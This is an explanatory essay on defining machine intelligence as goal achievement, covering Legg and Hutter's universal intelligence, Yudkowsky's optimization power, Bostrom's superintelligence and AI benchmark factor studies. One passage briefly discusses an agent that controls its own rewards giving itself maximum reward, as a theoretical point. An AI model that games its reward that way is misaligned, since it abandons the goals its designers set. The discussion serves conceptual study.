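# Defining "smarter than human" as faster or more successful goal achievement

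## What "smarter than human" has been taken to mean

In writing about artificial intelligence, "smarter than human" usually means that a machine achieves goals faster or more successfully than people do. This usage relies on the goal-achievement definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The phrase nearly always appears with two other terms. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence far beyond the human level, caused by machines designing better machines.

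The definition is still in use. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel use a version of it in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel recounts giving the definition in almost the same words when someone asked what intelligence is.

The comparison between machines and people predates the definition based on goal achievement. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a British statistician and colleague of Alan Turing, described an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good inferred an intelligence explosion. He did not define intelligence. He took the list of human intellectual activities as given and required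 the machine to surpass the best person at each one.

Good did not require the machine to be fast, either. He expected electronic pulses to be perhaps a million times faster than the brain's, but still thought it fairly probable that the machine would have to do an enormous number of things at once, as the brain does. He wrote that in chess the machine had the advantage in speed and accuracy, and the human player in imagination. He also worried about what a win at chess would prove, since a program might beat a grandmaster with a stored opening trap. He proposed shuffling the pieces on the back rank before each game, which gives 1,440 different starting positions and makes memorised openings useless. Later writers shared this worry and wanted success to carry over to situations nobody had prepared the machine for.

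By the 2000s psychologists and computer scientists had defined intelligence in many ways without agreeing on a definition. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about 70: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and group statements, 35 from psychologists, and 18 from AI researchers, including Legg and Hutter's own. They differ widely. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test, thought the fundamental faculty was judgement. Lewis Terman, who adapted Binet's test for Americans, thought intelligence was the ability to think abstractly. Edwin Boring defined it as whatever intelligence tests measure. Robert Sternberg defined it as skill at getting whatever one wants out of life, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky defined it as the ability to solve hard problems.

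Legg and Hutter found three features that recur across definitions of intelligence: it belongs to an individual agent that interacts with an environment, it is related to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They left out learning, reasoning and understanding because they regarded these as means to achieving goals, without which an agent would fail in too many environments. They granted that it is hard to argue that any one definition is objectively correct, and defended theirs as concise and general.

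The words "wide range" matter because a system can excel at one task and fail when that task changes. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), the longer paper that turns the sentence into a formal score, again uses chess as its example. If someone changed the rules, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until engineers reworked it.

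Only some of the definitions in the collection mention speed. Ray Kurzweil defined intelligence as the optimal use of limited resources, "including time", to achieve goals. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum wanted an adequate solution found "rapidly" in an immense space of possibilities, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon asked for suitable behaviour within some limits of speed. A statement signed by 52 experts mentions quickness, but only in learning. Most of the other definitions don't mention speed, and neither does the one sentence that Legg and Hutter drew from them all. The phrase "faster or more successfully" therefore includes speed, as Kurzweil's definition does, although the best-known form of the definition leaves it out.

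### Agents, environments and goals

An agent is whatever chooses actions, such as a person, a dog or a chess program. Its environment is whatever responds to those actions with observations and results. A goal is what the agent is trying to bring about. A tester has to communicate the goal to the agent, which can be difficult in practice. Language is enough for people, but it works badly with dogs, and a tester cannot assume that it will work with an arbitrary machine.

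Legg and Hutter set the agent's goal the way an animal trainer does, with rewards. The agent receives a reward signal indicating how good its present situation is, and it aims to collect as much reward as possible. Every agent therefore has the same fixed goal, but that goal can cover any task, since the environment may give rewards for winning a game, solving a puzzle or fetching a stick.

Their illustration is a guessing game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether none, one or two will show heads. A right guess wins both coins and a wrong guess wins nothing. The player is the agent, the guesses are its actions, and whatever tosses the coins and pays out is the environment. Fair coins show exactly one head half the time and two heads a quarter of the time, so a player who always guesses one earns an average of 50 cents a round, while a player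 who always guesses two earns 25. If the coins lean heavily towards heads, two becomes the better guess, and an intelligent player will notice this after some rounds and switch. The description applies equally well to a child, a trained parrot or a twenty-line program, because it specifies the roles of player and game but not how either works inside.

### Why researchers wanted a definition by results

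Legg and Hutter wanted one measure that would cover humans, dogs, flies, robots and programs without bodies, and existing tests could not provide it. An IQ score only compares a person with other people, with the average set at 100. A comparison group of machines would change with every advance in technology, and some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, made the same complaint by imagining that the Wright brothers had judged their aeroplane by a "Fly-Q" test standardised on the average pigeon.

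The Turing test, which a machine passes if human judges cannot tell its conversation from a person's, has a related fault. Yudkowsky points out that anything indistinguishable from a bird must be able to fly, but knowing this doesn't help someone build an aeroplane. A useful definition of intelligence should likewise describe the ability itself, without requiring resemblance to humans.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, adopted the goal-achievement definition as a starting point partly for a more practical reason. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* explains that people mostly want to know whether an AI system will perform well enough to replace a human worker, or to improve itself without human help. Whether it does so through consciousness or brute calculation is a separate question. *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*,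 a page on the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies similar reasoning to a hypothetical AI that does world-class research thousands of times faster than the best scientists. Even if some people denied that it was truly intelligent, its effect on the world would be enormous.

Not everyone accepted that results are enough. Ricardo Gudwin, whose definition in the survey is close to Legg and Hutter's, thought that testing a system's behaviour could not settle whether it was intelligent, and wanted to examine its architecture. The philosophers Ned Block and John Searle argued that a machine could in principle pass a conversational test without any real intelligence, for instance by looking up its answers in a huge table. Legg and Hutter replied that if a system performs well in a wide range of environments, nothing else matters. But they also warned against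 measuring the wrong result. If success meant survival or number of offspring, bacteria might count as the most intelligent life on Earth.

### From "intelligent" to "superintelligent"

Legg and Hutter's sentence doesn't mention humans. Some years earlier, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had used humans as the standard in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), where he defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. A superintelligence could be a digital computer, a network of computers or a culture of brain tissue, and it might or might not be conscious.

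Bostrom did not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences, although they do things that no single person can. He argued that they are not intellects and that in many fields they do much worse than one human brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". The definition given at the start of this section, which includes the phrase "domains of interest", comes from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It compares the machine with humans in general, whereas the 1998 version compared it with the best human brains.

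According to MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, a machine with greater-than-human intelligence must achieve goals more effectively than humans can, and in a wider range of environments. The FAQ distinguishes "smarter" from "faster". A human brain copied into a computer and run at very high speed would be a faster-than-human intelligence, but not immediately a smarter one.

### What "faster or more successfully" leaves open

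In its popular form, the definition is that a machine is smarter than a human if it achieves goals faster or more successfully. This covers several kinds of advantage. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, compares them to the ways of being a better baker, who might bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better ones. Applying the definition to an actual machine and actual people requires answering at least six questions.

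- Whose goals? Sternberg counted success at whatever a person happens to want, which may be good grades for one and basketball for another. In Legg and Hutter's set-up the rewards come from the environment, so whoever designs the test picks the goal.
- Which tasks? Good asked for all intellectual activities, Bostrom for practically every field, Legg and Hutter for a wide range. None of these phrases settles how much chess should count against chemistry.
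- Which humans? Good and the Bostrom of 1998 chose the very best. An average adult, or a team of specialists with a good library, would set quite a different standard.
- How much time? A child learns quickly and yet fails at things an adult can do at once, so the verdict depends on how long the test runs. With no time limit, Legg and Hutter observe, an agent might succeed by trying a vast number of possible solutions, which need not take much intelligence.
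- What resources? If two agents do equally well and one of them needs far more to do it, MIRI is inclined to call the thriftier one more intelligent. Legg and Hutter disagree: a rat that could learn and solve problems like a human would not be more intelligent than a human merely because its brain was smaller. Tools raise a further difficulty. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, as Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, remarks, cars would drive no faster than before.
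- What unit? Yudkowsky wanted a number, as an aircraft designer wants a figure for lift, and proposed to measure "optimization power": how far an agent pushes outcomes up its own order of preference, counted in bits. He conceded that once resources come into it he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which some pairs of minds have no ranking at all.

The definition of "smarter than human" matters for predicting an intelligence explosion because, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, intelligence can grow exponentially only if there is a scale to place it on. The definition also determines what is supposed to explode. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) distinguishes an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence, and predicting one does not amount to predicting the other.

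## How success at goals is measured

Placing agents on a scale requires turning their success at goals into a number, and there are two well-known proposals for doing so. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence adds up an agent's expected success over every environment a computer could simulate. Yudkowsky's optimization power measures how unlikely it would be to reach an equally good outcome by chance.

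### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter begin with a single environment, where the agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 on every turn. Adding up the rewards is an inadequate measure of success because the result depends on when the tester stops counting. In their example, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 on every turn. Another explores for 80 turns, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 on every later turn. After 100 turns, the first agent has about 90 and the second has 36. After 1,000 turns, the second is ahead, by 936 to about 900.

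The standard remedy is discounting, which shrinks each reward by a fixed factor for every turn of delay. With a factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 after ten turns and about 0.004 after a hundred. An agent scored this way has little reason to plan more than 20 turns ahead. Legg and Hutter rejected discounting because, for any such horizon, some task requires planning further ahead. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses, for example, but not for chess. They instead allow only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, even over an unlimited future. The rewards in each environment then determine how much early success is worth compared with late success. The agent's score in an environment μ is V, the total reward it can expect to collect.

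V is an expected total because a single result can mislead. Suppose a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who says yes gets the note, and a player who says no loses it. After a few rounds, any sensible player will say yes every time, not knowing that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes in round 13. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no in that round and survive. Legg and Hutter still call yes the intelligent answer because they measure whether an agent takes the actions most likely to succeed given what it knows, which the popular phrase "more successful" doesn't capture.

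The dim player does better in this particular game, so a fair score has to cover many games. There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers (for k = 1 to 4) and gives 58 as the fifth, but an examiner would mark 58 wrong.

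Their measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given thing. A string of a trillion zeros has a very small K, because a short loop will print it. A record of a trillion random coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a trillion, since no program much shorter than the record could reproduce it. For an environment, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes how the environment behaves. Every extra bit halves the weight, so the weight of an environment is 2^(−K(μ)). The whole score is

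Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ.

Here π is the agent, which the formula represents only by the actions it chooses after each possible history. Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

A toy case with three environments shows how the sum works. The scores are invented, and real environments have much larger values of K.

| Environment | K | Weight | Human's V | Human's share | Machine's V | Machine's share |
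|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.450 | 0.4 | 0.200 |
| B | 2 | 1/4 | 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.8 | 0.200 |
| C | 3 | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.8 | 0.100 |
| Total | | | | 0.55 | | 0.50 |

The human has the higher weighted score, although the machine did far better in two of the three environments. A plain average would put the machine ahead, by 0.67 to 0.47. Because different weights can produce a different winner, "more successful" has no definite meaning here until someone fixes the weights.

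Legg and Hutter check the formula against a series of simple agents. Deep Blue has a V close to the maximum in chess, but its total is very low because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. An agent that acts at random also does badly almost everywhere. A better agent keeps a table of which action has earned rewards after each observation. It still fails in a game that rewards only alternating between "up" and "down", because it doesn't keep track of its own last action. A longer memory fixes this, but the agent still fails on a playground slide, where resting at the bottom earns a small reward every turn. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down on the next turn earns sixteen times as much as a turn of resting. Only an agent that looks two turns ahead will choose to climb. At each step the more capable agent gets the higher score, as one would hope.

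AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter had designed earlier, has the highest possible Υ by construction. Before each action, it considers every computable environment that could have produced its history so far, giving more weight to the simpler ones. It then works through all the possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI can still make mistakes, since it has to learn about its environment like any other agent, and it would very probably say yes in round 13.

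The formula gives "smarter than human" an exact meaning but doesn't show which machines qualify. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can calculate K for every case. For the same reason, no computer can run AIXI, and even with K known, the calculation would be hopelessly long. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating Υ by generating random programs as environments, testing the agent in each one and weighting the results by program length. They also suggest replacing K with a measure that a computer can calculate and that takes running time into account. They did not run such a test in the 2007 paper, and they left open how well a human would score. They thought a person might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for handling information from human senses.

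### Optimization power

Yudkowsky's 2008 blog post *Measuring Optimization Power* uses the agent's own preferences, so a tester doesn't have to supply rewards. Given a list of possible outcomes and the agent's ranking of them, the tester counts the outcomes at least as good as the one the agent reached and divides by the total number of outcomes. A smaller fraction means a more successful agent. Because the fractions soon become tiny, Yudkowsky takes the base-2 logarithm of the inverse, which gives a score in bits. A fraction of one half scores one bit, a quarter scores two, and each further halving adds one more.

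Suppose there are 1,024 possible outcomes, and the agent reaches one of the best 4, which it likes equally well. It has then exerted log₂(1,024 / 4) = 8 bits of optimization power. Reaching the single best of a million outcomes would be about 19.9 bits.

Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence and Yudkowsky's bits measure different things, though they sound alike because MIRI calls Legg and Hutter's definition the "optimization power" concept of intelligence. Universal intelligence scores an agent on goals set from outside, over an endless range of environments, while Yudkowsky's bits measure a single result by the agent's own wishes. Yudkowsky did not equate bits in one field with intelligence, which he defined as "efficient cross-domain optimization". To be intelligent in this sense, an agent must succeed in many fields without using excessive resources.

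The number of bits depends on how finely an observer divides the outcomes. Suppose the 4 good outcomes are houses that a builder might put up, and the other 1,020 are useless piles of material. A second observer notices that each house could have a front door in any of eight colours, which make no difference to the builder. This observer counts 32 good outcomes out of 1,052, so the score falls from 8 bits to log₂(1,052 / 32), or about 5 bits, even though the builder has done the same work and built the same house. If the second observer had ignored the doors and divided each useless pile into eight kinds, there would be 4 good outcomes out of 8,164, and the score would have risen to about 11 bits.

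*How to measure optimisation power*, a later post, raises a similar doubt about the one-in-a-million case by asking what "a million random tries" means. A sensible answer is to use probabilities instead of counting outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review, asks how likely a result at least this good would have been by default, if the agent had done nothing or had taken some standard action. If the four houses together had a default probability of 4 in 1,024, painting the doors in different colours divides that probability into smaller pieces without changing the total, so the score stays at 8 bits. Yudkowsky had already allowed for this change, since he asked for a "measure" on the space of outcomes and said that counting was only one way to get it.

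The score depends on the default. A reader commenting on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and thinks that finding the right default is practically the whole problem. Another reader objects that anyone who knows how a machine works will expect it to succeed, so its success is unsurprising and its score should fall to zero. The reply is that the default has to leave out the agent. This is easy for a coin but harder for a builder, because without the builder the plot might have stayed empty or the owner might have hired someone else, and the builder's score would be quite different in each case.

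Using only the agent's ranking also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. The second-best of three outcomes is worth the same 0.58 bits whether it is almost as good as the best or hardly better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to include these differences by measuring every outcome's value from the worst one. This fails if the list of outcomes includes an imaginary catastrophe that has no chance of happening. Nearly all the value then lies in avoiding the catastrophe, which would not have happened anyway, so the agent gets almost no credit for anything it did.

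A single outcome can also be luck. Someone who wins a one-in-a-million lottery scores 19.9 bits with no skill. The review therefore averages the bits over everything that might follow from an action. Even then, an agent that picks at random from 1,024 outcomes, with no ties in its ranking, averages about 1.4 bits rather than zero. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody will be able to calculate the exact figure for most real problems. He offered the idea as a standard to compare rougher methods with.

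### Easy goals and missing motivation

If intelligence were measured only by how often an agent achieves its goals, an agent could score highest by wanting very little. Someone who only wants to watch television at home, and succeeds nearly every evening, would score higher than a mathematician who works on a famous problem and fails most years.

Counting bits is better than counting successes. With the same 1,024 outcomes, an agent that is content with any of 512 of them and always gets one scores 1 bit each time. An agent that ranks all 1,024, hopes for the top one and gets the third has failed by its own standard, but it scores log₂(1,024 / 3), or about 8.4 bits.

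Someone watching television is still hard to score. Very few of the possible arrangements of matter in a room include a comfortable person and a working television, so a plain count of possible states gives the viewer enormous optimization power. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses this example and hesitates to accept the result. If the measure instead compares the outcome with a default based on an ordinary evening, the viewer scores close to zero, because they would have been watching television anyway. That score seems right, but only because someone chose the default with that answer in mind.

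Universal intelligence avoids the problem by not letting the agent choose its goals. It does include easy environments, and Legg and Hutter describe a very complex one that gives every agent the full reward, even an agent that does nothing. Because all agents score the same there, that environment cannot affect their ranking.

Measuring success at a goal set from outside also causes problems when the agent doesn't share that goal. Consider a bright child taking Raven's progressive matrices, a test that asks which shape continues a pattern. If the child would rather be playing outside and ticks answers at random, the score will be low. Legg and Hutter grant that an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" without having any objective, but reply that such intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. That reply doesn't fit the child, who already has an ability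 that would show if someone offered a prize, or in a game the child enjoys.

The formula has no term for motivation, because π represents what the agent actually does. Legg and Hutter rank the random agent lowest, "at least among those that are not actively trying to perform badly". An agent trying to do badly would score even lower, but it could still be capable of doing well. For example, a pupil who gets every answer wrong on a long true-or-false test must know the material about as well as one who gets every answer right.

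Legg and Hutter report that people who test animals tend to build human senses, movements and motives into their tests, and that rats learn some relationships much more easily through smell than through other senses. An animal that fails to earn a food reward may have been unable to solve the problem, or it may never have worked out what the problem was. The same uncertainty applies when a machine that learns from reward fails a test.

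A child who scribbles some answers on a test and runs outside rates higher on optimization power than on the test itself, because the child got what they wanted. But the tester must know what the child wanted to give that rating.

### Goals that depend on the observer

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". In *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence* (2020), the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton asks what it means for a system to have a goal. The person living in a house finds it useful to think of the thermostat as trying to keep the rooms at a certain temperature, while a technician repairing it thinks about its parts and has no use for the idea that it has a goal. Sutton concludes, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that having a goal depends on the relation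 between a system and an observer. A system achieves goals if its outcomes are more useful for understanding it than its mechanisms are.

An observer can make any outcome look like a success by inventing a goal to fit it. Yudkowsky gives the example of 30 coin tosses that produce a random-looking string, one of about a billion possible strings. If a hidden mind wanted exactly that string, it achieved 30 bits of optimization. To rule out such cases, he requires that a goal shorten the description of events. Specifying which string the mind wanted takes as much space as writing out the string, so the hidden mind explains nothing. Likewise, if a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to adds nothing. A goal is useful for describing a strong chess player, because spectators who can't predict the player's moves can often use the goal of winning to predict the result.

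Yudkowsky accepts that this test depends on who applies it. A sufficiently powerful mind might be able to predict human brains as people predict the parts of a machine, and would then have no need to think of humans as having goals. This matters less when people compare themselves with machines, because no human can predict another person or a large AI system by working through the mechanism step by step. People therefore need to talk about goals.

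The more serious difficulty is working out which goal a system has. A chess program that narrowly loses to every beginner could be a weak player built to win or a strong one built to give beginners an enjoyable game. The results fit both readings, yet the program always fails under the first and always succeeds under the second. Yudkowsky would use some of the evidence to work out what a mind wants and some to work out how powerful it is, but the same evidence may support more than one pair of answers equally well. More varied evidence, such as the program's games against a grandmaster, would help.

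Survival is the wrong goal for measuring intelligence. Legg and Hutter remark that, by that measure, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Requiring success in "a wide range of environments" doesn't exclude bacteria, since they live in places where no human could. But they lack a wide range of goals. A bacterium can't learn chess or find its way through a maze for an unfamiliar reward, while a person can do both.

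One response to all these cases is to give success a smaller part in the definition. The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as adapting to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources, whatever the results. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a commentary on Wang's proposal, praises much of it but argues that success at tasks should count for slightly more, because that is closer to how people describe intelligent animals and human experts. This seems right, since a surgeon who adapted well but lost every patient would not be highly regarded.

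### Building the goal into the environment

Legg and Hutter kept success as the measure. Their environments supply the rewards, so every agent faces the same collection of goals, and none can score well just by having modest goals of its own. The tester doesn't have to decide what goal a thermostat, a bacterium or a chess program has, only measure how much reward it earns. A thermostat would earn something in environments that reward a steady temperature and very little in most others. The chess program that lets beginners win would score badly if losing earned no reward.

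This verdict may be wrong for the obliging program, as it may be for the bored child. The framework assumes that the agent is trying to maximise the reward. If it isn't, Υ measures willingness and ability together. A tester who wants to measure ability alone has to find something the agent will work for.

A measure based on reward must also specify what determines the reward. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that rewards for particular agents are not built into the universe. When a person touches something hot, the pain is the person's own interpretation of what happened. However, if reward were part of the agent, an agent with complete control over its rewards could give itself the maximum all the time, which they compare to taking drugs. They say a more accurate framework would have three parts: an agent, an environment, and a separate goal system that rewards the agent according to the state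 of the environment. For simplicity, they made the goal system part of the environment. This is harmless in a board game with agreed rules, but less so when comparing people and machines at work, because somebody has to define the goal system.

It is also doubtful whether reward can represent every goal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists among the field's unexamined assumptions the idea that all goals are well thought of in terms of maximising reward. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) cites recent theoretical work which suggests that reward signals cannot fully express some meaningful goals and tasks. For example, an agent's goal might be to stay unpredictable to an opponent by choosing left or right with equal chance on every turn. The reward depends on the moves the agent makes, not on how it chooses them. If the agent tosses a coin for each move, its expected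 reward is an average over all possible lists of moves, so under any reward rule at least one fixed list earns as much or more. An agent that always plays that list would therefore do at least as well as the coin-tosser while being perfectly predictable.

*Goals and the Structure of Experience* observes that much biological learning seems easier to explain by internal drives than by external rewards. For example, a child may take a clock apart to see what is inside, without being promised a reward. Curiosity would raise the child's score on Legg and Hutter's measure only if it later helped the child earn a reward in some environment.

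This last gap is smaller than it looks for tasks that people would pay a machine to do, because an employer or customer can usually say what counts as a good result. It is larger for an agent that sets its own goals, as scientists do when they decide which questions are worth asking.

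## Ranking humans and machines across many goals

The human's lead in the toy case, 0.55 to 0.50, depended on weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 for environments A, B and C. If the weights of A and C are swapped, the human's total falls to about 0.29 and the machine's rises to 0.65, although neither has become better or worse at anything. Given their scores in each environment, the human leads only if the weight of A is greater than the weight of B plus 1.2 times the weight of C.

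Ranking a human and a machine would require no weights if one did at least as well as the other in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no agent has this advantage over another across all computable environments. For example, two agents might have the same experiences and act identically until one goes left and the other goes right. Some environment produces those experiences and then gives full reward forever to any agent that goes left and nothing to the rest. Another environment does the same for going right, so each agent does better than the other in at least one environment. Even an agent that never acts does better than a brilliant one in environments that punish activity.

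### Weights from a reference machine

Legg and Hutter weight each environment by the length of its shortest program, K, which depends on the programming language. The language is set by the choice of reference machine, an idealised computer that can run every possible program. Switching to another reference machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, however complex the environment. *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) reports that Legg and Hutter therefore thought it acceptable to pick one, though they warned that the choice could affect how agents compare.

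A fixed difference in program length does little harm in prediction. As Leike and Hutter note, a program that guesses the next digit of a sequence makes only a limited number of extra mistakes if it starts from a different universal Turing machine. But a difference of ten bits can multiply or divide a weight by 1,024, and in the toy case two bits are enough to change the winner. If C's program shrinks from three bits to one and A's grows from one to three, their weights reverse and the machine wins.

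Hibbard proved that whoever chooses the reference machine can make one environment count for almost everything. For example, a machine could run chess against a particular opponent as the one-digit program "1" and require every other working program to begin with eleven zeros. Chess would then have a weight of 1/2, and all other environments together would have a weight of less than a thousandth. An agent's score would be half its success at chess plus less than a thousandth, so Deep Blue would rank above almost everyone who plays worse chess.

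Hutter helped to write the original measure, but his results with Leike are more damaging to it. Any agent that a computer can run, even one that never does anything, can score as close to the maximum as one likes if the right reference machine is chosen. AIXI, the idealised agent that gets the top score when the measure uses AIXI's own machine, can do terribly when the measure uses a different one. Suppose AIXI's first action is to go left. Leike and Hutter describe an environment where going left at the start means no reward ever again and any other first action brings the full reward for ever. They then choose a machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight, so AIXI scores close to 0 and an agent that starts by going right scores close to 1. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

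A defender of universal intelligence can fairly reply that nobody would use these machines, which Leike and Hutter themselves call unnatural choices. But nobody has worked out what makes a machine natural. Leike and Hutter report that Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily they imitate one another and found that no stable solution exists. Another idea is to admit only machines that can imitate some standard machine with a short extra program, but this leaves open what the standard should be.

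That rule would also allow some bad machines. Leike and Hutter construct one that makes AIXI follow a fixed routine by giving a high weight to a world that punishes any departure from it forever. AIXI abandons the routine only when it expects almost no reward from continuing. If that threshold is a thousandth of the maximum reward, this machine needs only ten extra bits to run the standard machine's programs.

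Giving the same weight to all environments of the same size can make every agent score the same. Hibbard proved this for a finite collection of environments, each with a limited number of internal states and none ever returning to an earlier state. Every agent's score is then the average of the possible rewards. The proof pairs each environment that gives a reward of 1 for a certain action in a certain state with another that gives 0 there and is otherwise identical. An agent can't tell the two apart until it has acted, and afterwards the knowledge is useless because that state never comes back, so whatever it gains in one environment it loses in the other. This is a version of the No Free Lunch theorem, which Wolpert and Macready had proved for optimisation methods in 1997.

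Learning can't help in Hibbard's collection because the past is no guide to the future. A useful measure has to favour environments with some regularity, as Legg and Hutter's does by giving simple ones more weight. How much more weight they should get is harder to settle. Occam's razor favours short answers, Hibbard observes, but here the environments are the questions, and longer programs arguably pose harder questions that deserve more weight. This gives some support to the reversed weights in the toy case. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) similarly objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the simpler ones determine nearly the whole score.

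Hibbard proposed writing the environments in an ordinary programming language, with arithmetic and limits on program length, so that they would resemble the physical world. This is sensible if the aim is to predict how a machine will do on Earth. But it also bases the weights on the world in which human brains evolved, which probably favours humans.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, but add that the agent must do it by using information. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. However, they deny that general intelligence can be reduced to a single quantity without being arbitrary. Someone could divide thinking into types of task, weight them, test a system on each and report that its intelligence is 3.56 according to Model X. They argue that there will always be a Model Y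 that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

This claim goes further than the theorems about reference machines. Hibbard, and later Leike and Hutter, proved that a perverse set of weights can reverse a ranking. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that reasonable sets of weights will also produce conflicting rankings. They don't construct a pair of models to prove it, and the amount of conflict must depend on whom or what one is comparing. They grant that a chess program is narrower than a human by almost any plausible standard. Some comparisons therefore hold under every sensible choice of weights, and the hard cases are pairs in which each side is far ahead at something important.

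They expect AI to produce many such pairs. They call intelligence that resembles our own "familiar intelligence" and the kind they expect from AI "strange intelligence", which is superhuman in some areas, below human level in others, and liable to surprising errors even where it is strong. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes present chatbots as "savant systems" that are already too good at some things, and too bad at others, to count as human-level. In their view, an AI that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but this doesn't show that it lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that humans lack it. By the same reasoning, a high IQ score doesn't show that a machine has the broad abilities that usually go with such a score in people.

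Humans also look less general when someone else chooses the tasks. People can't detect electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and most of their plans would fail quickly in the deep sea. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that people have changed the human standard whenever machines reached it. For example, chess was considered a high point of human intellect until computers mastered it.

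If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that there is no such scale, intelligence can't be what grows exponentially in an intelligence explosion. The events people call an intelligence explosion might still happen. If each new machine did better than the last at every task on a long list, the overall score would rise however the tasks were weighted, though the size of the rise would depend on the weights. A narrower ability could also grow exponentially by itself. Someone who predicts an explosion then has to name the ability and explain why its growth would have the consequences people expect from a growth in intelligence.

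Chilson and Schwitzgebel claim that reducing intelligence to a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that different abilities are only weakly correlated. Researchers can measure how strongly abilities are correlated.

### The case for a common scale

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this in 1904 and explained it by a general factor, g. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, g accounts for 40% to 60% of the differences in people's scores in most sets of tests. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* used four tests from a large British health study. The first principal component, which is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, accounted for 55% of the differences. A stricter model, which counts only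 the variation that the tests share, gave 40%.

*Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports that two different sets of varied tests put people in much the same order. People who are good at one task tend to be good at others, so most ways of weighting the tasks produce similar rankings of people. This tendency has many exceptions, since the correlations between single tests in the UK Biobank data were only about 0.3 to 0.4.

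Psychologists still disagree about what g is. It may be a real capacity that causes people to do well on many tests, or it may only summarise the fact that they do. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that test scores would also correlate if different tests drew on overlapping sets of smaller skills. Either account is enough for ranking people as they are, but the difference matters to someone who hopes to improve one ability and see the rest improve with it.

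AI systems have a common factor too, and by most measures it is stronger than the human one. The research group Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 language models on 10 benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) found that the first component captured 79% of the variation among 96 model configurations from July 2026 on 12 benchmarks. Krakauer got 90% from 19 models and five benchmarks. These percentages are not strictly comparable, because they depend on the number of benchmarks. With five unrelated benchmarks, the first component would still capture at least 20%.

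Part of the common factor is progress over time. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so benchmark scores rise together even if the benchmarks have little else in common. Most of the factor remained in two analyses that adjusted for this. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu adjusted for release date, using a somewhat different measure, and the share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though with so few models the true drop could be zero or much larger.

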